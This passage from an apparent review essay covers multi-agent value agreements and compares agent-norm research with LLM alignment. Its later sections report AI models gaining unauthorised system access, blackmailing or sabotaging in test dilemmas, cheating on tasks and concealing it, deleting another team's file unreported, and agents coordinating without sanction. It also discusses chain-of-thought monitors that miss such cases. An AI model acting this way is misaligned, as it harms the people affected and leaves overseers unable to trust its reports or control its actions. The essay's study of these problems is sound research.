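$$u_i(X) = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{x_{kj} - x_{i,kj}}{1 - \omega_{i,j}}\right)^{2}$$

In this formula, x_kj is the group's rating of alternative k under value j, x_i,kj is person i's own rating, and ω_i,j is the weight that person i gives the value. Utility reaches its maximum of zero when the group agrees with the person exactly. If the group's safety rating for the private car moves from 3 to 5, friend 2 loses (2 / 0.4)² = 25 and friend 3 loses (2 / 0.7)² ≈ 8.2. Friend 2 loses about three times as much because safety matters more to him. A similar function covers changes to the weights.

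Each agent also has two confidence bounds, which limit how far the group's matrix and weights may be from its own. Agents link up when the distances between them fall below both agents' bounds. Then each agent i repeatedly updates its matrix:

$$X_i(t+1) = P\Bigl[X_i(t) + \varepsilon\sum_{j \in N_i(t)}\bigl(X_j(t) - X_i(t)\bigr) + \alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i\bigl(X_i(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The middle term pulls the agent towards its current neighbours, N_i(t). The last term pulls it back towards its original views, with a strength α that shrinks over time, and P keeps the ratings on the scale. The weights change the same way. After every round, agents drop neighbours who are now too far away and add any who have come close enough. The clusters that remain connected are the groups, and each group's members converge on the value system with the highest total utility for that group.

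Suppose all four friends set their matrix bound at 7 and the bound on weights excludes nobody. Friend 2 is 6.6 away from friend 3, who is 4.7 away from friend 4, so these three are linked. Friend 1, who prefers the private car in every respect, is at least 8.1 away from each of the others and is linked to nobody. The linked friends settle on a safety rating of about 2.5 for the private car, while friend 1 keeps a rating of 7.

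Friends 2 and 4 are 8.1 apart, which is more than either one's bound, but friend 3 connects them. In a long chain like this, an agent could end up further from its original views than its bound is supposed to allow, because the update rule compares neighbours' current positions with each other and not with their starting positions.

The utility function also gives members a reason to exaggerate. Each group rating is an average that weights each member in proportion to 1 / (1 − ω)². A friend who raised a declared safety weight from 0.2 to 0.6 would have four times the influence on safety ratings, but less influence on power and tradition. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not test how such misreporting affects the method.

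### Results on the Dutch and European data

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on value systems from the same two sources, covering 876 Dutch participants and 36 European countries. They tried several confidence bounds based on the distances between all pairs of participants. The tightest was the first quartile, the distance within which a quarter of the pairs fall.

| Confidence bound | Dutch groups | European groups |
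|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

On the Dutch data, tighter bounds gave more people a high utility. The improvement was clearest for the weights, where the two tightest bounds also left fewer people with very low utility. The earlier method's utilitarian consensus had the widest spread and some very low utilities. Its egalitarian consensus kept everyone's utility for the decision matrix between −12.33 and −8, which protected the worst-off but gave most people less utility than the new method did. On the European data, with even two groups, utilities varied much less than with a single consensus.

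Some of this gain comes from the measure, total utility, which can never fall when a group splits. Each half could keep the old agreement and lose nothing, so its best new agreement is at least as good. Total utility therefore reaches its maximum when everyone is alone. The earlier method is also at a disadvantage in the comparison because its distance function does not give more weight to disagreements over values a person cares more about.

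Dividing the Dutch participants into eight groups gave nearly the same range and maximum of utility as dividing them into 45, many of which had only one member, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer eight. The groups also differ in ways that the single consensus hid. One ranks becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first among the six policies, and another ranks it last. A council could use that information, unlike a table of zeros.

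One of the two European groups consists mainly of eastern countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mainly western and leans towards permissiveness. Because each agent is an entire country, the method does not separate people from the same country into different groups. Germany leans towards permissiveness, for example, but 36% of its respondents called religion important in their lives.

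Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of values. In the European data, anyone who considers religion unimportant counts as "permissive", though a person can be secular and strict. Lera-Leri and colleagues, who devised this scheme, call it a simplified example. Liscio and colleagues object more generally that questionnaires often produce hypothetical answers that do not reflect how people behave, and they recommend studying people's choices together with their stated reasons. The Dutch consultation comes closer to this because it recorded both, although dividing points among policies is different from living with their effects, such as a nearby wind farm. Behaviour alone would not be enough to identify people's values either, as the drivers in Roadworld show.

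The researchers chose the confidence bounds instead of asking participants for them, so the tests show what would happen if people were willing to concede that much, but not whether they are. The tests also let every agent contact every other one. The method has not yet been tried in a system where agents know only a few neighbours, although that is the main attraction of a decentralised method where privacy matters.

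### Grouping the like-minded

A method that links similar agents and separates dissimilar ones might entrench the divisions it finds. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that it does not enforce permanent segregation, since agents can keep discovering new neighbours and links last only while agreements stay within the bounds. This shows only that groups can change. In both tests, every agent could already reach every other, yet the agents still separated at the tighter bounds. Discovering new neighbours does not bring two groups together if only similar agents can link.

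Liscio and colleagues want people to talk with others who hold different values, partly because such conversations help people discover their own. Software could support this by introducing members of different groups to each other. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, among other uses, aiming marketing or electoral campaigns at specific groups, which would give campaigners a reason to keep the groups apart.

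Separate agreements also work only where each group can follow its own. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, which is possible if the groups live apart. The car-sharing scheme, however, has ten cars and needs one set of booking rules. If its households formed three groups with different ideas of fairness, the groups would still have to negotiate, and the method includes no procedure for that.

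## Botti's argument about LLM agents, compared with mainstream alignment

Unlike the agents described so far, most of the agents that companies have rushed to build since 2023 do not keep their goals, norms and values where a program can read them. These are LLM agents, which use a large language model to decide what to do, and the industry calls systems built from them "agentic AI". Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that this is a new name for an old idea, and that decades of research on agents, including research on safety, therefore apply. His article contains no experiments. His argument depends on whether the old definition of an agent fits LLM agents and whether the old methods work on them. The methods might not work even if the definition fits.

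### The case against a new name

Botti takes his definition of an agent from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 described it as a computing system situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Flexible" means that the agent responds in time to changes, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and can deal with other agents or people. The definition does not specify how the agent decides. Botti draws the agent as a box with a question mark inside, between sensors and actuators, and any technique can fill the box, from hand-written rules to an LLM.

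He then matches the features of LLM systems to older ideas. A "planner" model that hands subtasks to "executor" models resembles hierarchical task planning. A model that chooses between a web search and a calculator is choosing from a repertoire of actions. He also quotes an IBM article that takes the opposing view, that agentic AI is the framework and AI agents are its building blocks. IBM's example is a smart home where an overall system pursues energy efficiency by coordinating agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti replies that this is a multi-agent system whose agents happen to cooperate.

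Botti thinks the new names cause problems. Developers who do not know they are building agents will miss the literature on agents and repeat its mistakes. Engineers and researchers will use different words for the same thing, or redundant ones such as "agentic AI agents". Readers will also credit today's laboratories with inventing autonomy and collaboration between programs, though researchers were already describing both in the 1990s.

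An LLM can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the code to carry them out, whereas a hard-coded BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans. Botti grants that this is new, calls it a leap in capability and considers the excitement justified. He also tells researchers in his own field to catch up, for instance by giving BDI agents an LLM-based planner.

The definition is easy to satisfy, since Botti's first example of an agent is a thermostat. LLM agents meet it, but that is little help in predicting how they will behave. Some of his allies require more of an agent. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, hold that true agency only emerges in relation to others, and call "agentic" a misnomer for systems that cannot handle such relations. Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, a one-slide comparison, classes agentic AI as "conceptually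 single agent", though his title uses the word that Botti most wants to retire. The disagreement matters in practice because the old methods should apply almost directly if LLM agents are already agents in the full sense. Otherwise, somebody first has to build the parts that those methods work on.

### What the safety claim covers

Botti makes his claim about safety in only a few sentences. He writes that researchers on bounded and adjustable autonomy have long discussed agents that become uncontrollable or cause unintended harm. He adds that frameworks exist for building constraints or ethical standards into an agent's decisions, and that developers can adapt them to LLM agents "rather than starting from scratch". He does not name any of these frameworks.

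Bounded autonomy limits what an agent may do by itself. In the car-sharing scheme, a household's agent might be allowed to book any car but not to spend more than €20 a week. With adjustable autonomy, control passes between the agent and a person as the situation changes, so the agent might book routine trips alone but ask Marta before breaking a norm on her behalf. The ethical frameworks would include designs like the norm-aware agents described earlier.

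The first two ideas carry over well to LLM agents because they do not depend on how the agent thinks. A spending limit in the payment system binds an LLM agent exactly as it binds a BDI agent. But external limits and an agent's values can both fail, so each has to guard against failures of the other. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

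### The 2026 chapter

In February 2026, Botti published a longer Spanish version, *Agentic AI y Multiagentic*, as a chapter for Funcas, the research foundation of Spain's savings banks. It adds a distinction between three levels, which he takes from the computer scientist Jacques Ferber. The conceptual level defines what an agent is, the architectural level describes its internal structure, and the technological level is the means of building it. He argues that agentic AI mainly changes the technology and leaves the concept of an agent unchanged.

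This makes his argument about names more precise, but it also shows a gap in his argument about safety. Many of the field's methods for norms and values belong to the middle level. Criado Pacheco's agent, for example, needs a store of norms and a step that compares them with its desires. A new technology can remove both without changing the definition of an agent.

Botti suggests how an LLM agent might fit the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Its beliefs would be contextual embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the text it is processing. Its desires would be prompts, and its intentions would be the sequences of actions it generates. A person can read the prompts and the action sequences, but not the embeddings.

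In 2025 Botti called the current use of "agentic" incorrect, but by 2026 he accepted "agentic AI" if it meant a stage of neurosymbolic integration in which generative models are combined with structured knowledge and existing agent theory. He still thought that "multiagentic" lacked rigour. In both texts he hoped for hybrid systems in which, for example, a neural network interprets a situation and a symbolic planner decides what to do and enforces constraints. He expected such systems to combine agents, generative AI and responsible AI.

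The chapter also gives more attention to open systems, for which Botti recommends drawing mainly on "normas" and, more generally, on agreement technologies. The Spanish word can mean norms or technical standards, and the matching sentence in the English article has "standards", so he may mean shared communication protocols as much as obligations and penalties. Either way, his tradition has most to offer in open systems, because no single company trains all the agents in them.

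Botti writes that chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, is not genuine reasoning as the field understands it and is closer to a search through possible solutions. Later results have made this claim less convincing. Nine months after the chapter, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof is valid however it was found, so if chain-of-thought is only search, there is no obvious limit to what search can do. Botti's contrast between reasoning and search is also odd within his own tradition, because the same chapter says that classical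 symbolic agents plan by logical deduction or search.

For safety, it matters more whether the written steps reveal what produced the action. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) expects them to reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's activations directly.

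### Explicit structures or trained weights

"Value alignment" is a loose term. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers and found that definitions varied and were often shallow or missing. The leading AI companies mostly align a model by training it until it behaves as intended, which leaves its values spread across billions of numerical weights. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), Tzeng and Dignum call this the implicit approach, in contrast to explicit ones such as Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy. Someone who disputes the taxonomy's definition of fairness can find the entry and change it. Anthropic also writes down the values it wants its model to have, in a document called Claude's constitution, but the document affects the model only through training.

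A central question is therefore how well trained values carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text, then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training text | Rate of misbehaviour |
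|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethics (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same kind of text (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last row is surprising because the model never faces a dilemma itself or uses any tools in that training text. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

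These results bring the two traditions a little closer. Osman's definition of value-aware AI requires a system to explain behaviour in terms of values, and examples of such explanations improved behaviour in this study. The results also weaken an objection by Dignum and Dignum, who doubt that models can learn justified norm violations from data because they are rare and varied. Such violations show what a norm is worth to people, as when a man speeds to get his partner to hospital to give birth. Kutasov and colleagues did not test justified rule-breaking, but they found that a small amount of well-reasoned text can affect behaviour in quite different settings.

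The effect has limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Seven months after their report, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

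Gaps in explicit values are easier to see than gaps in trained ones. Explicit values cover only what their designers wrote down, and a new community may need new definitions, as the users of uHelp did, but a designer can see that an entry is missing. Nobody knows where the coverage of trained values ends until a test or an accident reveals it.

### Whose values count

A company that trains one model for everybody has to choose one set of values for it, at least as a starting point. Tzeng and Dignum argue that whose values to follow is a question of ethics and social choice, which optimisation cannot settle. They think multi-agent systems are the right way to approach this question because different agents can represent different people. In their example, residents, developers and advocacy groups state their values, argue and negotiate over a city's land use, and the planner revises the plan.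 Dignum and Dignum add that today's models learn mainly from Western data, although other societies have different value structures.

LLM agents can follow different users. Marta's agent and her neighbour's could run on the same model, with prompts that describe two ideas of fairness, but both would still share whatever the company trained into the model. The multi-agent approach also involves choices made centrally. Somebody writes the rules of the negotiation, and in the experiments on group agreements the researchers decided how much each participant would concede.

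The two approaches also tend to deal with different kinds of value. Hardly anyone in the car scheme would want an agent that blackmails people, so there is nothing to negotiate, and it makes sense to train every model not to do it. But reasonable people disagree about who should get the cars at rush hour, and a company in San Francisco has no special standing to settle that dispute.

### Sanctions or training

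Training affects how agents behave. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. All three faced the same scenarios, so the differences come from the models, but the test cannot separate the effect of alignment training from that of general ability. Developers can also change such behaviour quickly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working alone, found training fixes that improved benchmark results for ten kinds of failure. However,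 given what happened with Sonnet 4.5, better benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look.

Norms rely on the threat of a penalty instead. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, nearly tested this on LLM agents. He gave 22 models a set of security exercises, first without a rule against cheating, then with one, and finally with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large effect for a few lines of text. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest wording, and in four models a stricter prompt increased cheating. A rule in a prompt is evidently one of the soft guardrails of agentic AI, which Chopra's slide contrasts with the "hard guardrails" of formal protocols.

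This tested a threat, not a working system of sanctions in which agents would lose something and adjust. It is unclear what an LLM agent could lose. Criado Pacheco's agent weighs a penalty against its desires because its designer built it to do so. If an LLM agent returns car 3 at 12% charge, Marta pays the €15, and the model behind the agent may never register the loss. Sanctions might still work on the people involved, since Marta can switch to another agent and the first agent's developer can lose customers.

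### Unreadable intentions and undetected violations

Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that an LLM agent has no readable store of intentions like a BDI agent's, and that observers have to infer its intentions from its behaviour. This undermines designs that work inside the agent. In Winikoff and colleagues' method, for example, the agent chooses between plans whose consequences a developer has labelled. An LLM agent makes up its plans as it goes, so nobody has labelled their consequences. The agent could label them itself, but then the check would depend on the judgement it was meant to check.

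Enforcement from outside looks more promising because it does not require the platform to inspect agents' reasoning, which it could never do in an open system with agents built by strangers. MaNEA monitors what agents do, so it would make no difference if one of them ran on an LLM. But it has to recognise violations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and reading their chain-of-thought also missed some cases. The institute relied on people to review the runs.

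Some violations are much easier to catch. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A norm against deleting other teams' files would have covered the case, and a log of deletions would have shown the breach. Such norms should transfer to LLM agents with little change. But someone has to foresee the problem and write the rule, which is harder when the agent can do almost anything.

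Dignum and Dignum propose a way to address the problem of unreadable intentions. They would start with a traditional agent and let an LLM fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The agent keeps explicit goals and checks that the expected result has come about. In their example, an assistant cannot get an appointment with the right person and books one with somebody else. A traditional agent overseeing the LLM would notice the wrong name because its goal is explicit.

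In the file store case, a check on the goal alone would have passed, because the agent did free up space as expected. The outer agent would therefore also need norms about side effects. But tighter constraints on the LLM would sacrifice more of the flexibility that Botti regards as the real advance. That may be a good trade in a hospital or a bank, but a poor one for an assistant whose owner wants it to handle whatever comes up.

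Dignum and Dignum also argue that many risks come from agents acting together without mechanisms for trust and collective oversight, while most work on agentic AI considers one agent at a time. Recent events support this argument. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of a large group of OpenAI agents that had communicated and acted together in ways OpenAI had not sanctioned. Botti's field has studied coordination between agents for over thirty years, but mostly on the assumption that different people built the agents for different purposes. Copies of one model are likely to share the same flaws, and one copy's good reputation is little evidence of how the copies will behave as a group. Neither Botti nor Dignum and Dignum test the field's methods on such a group.
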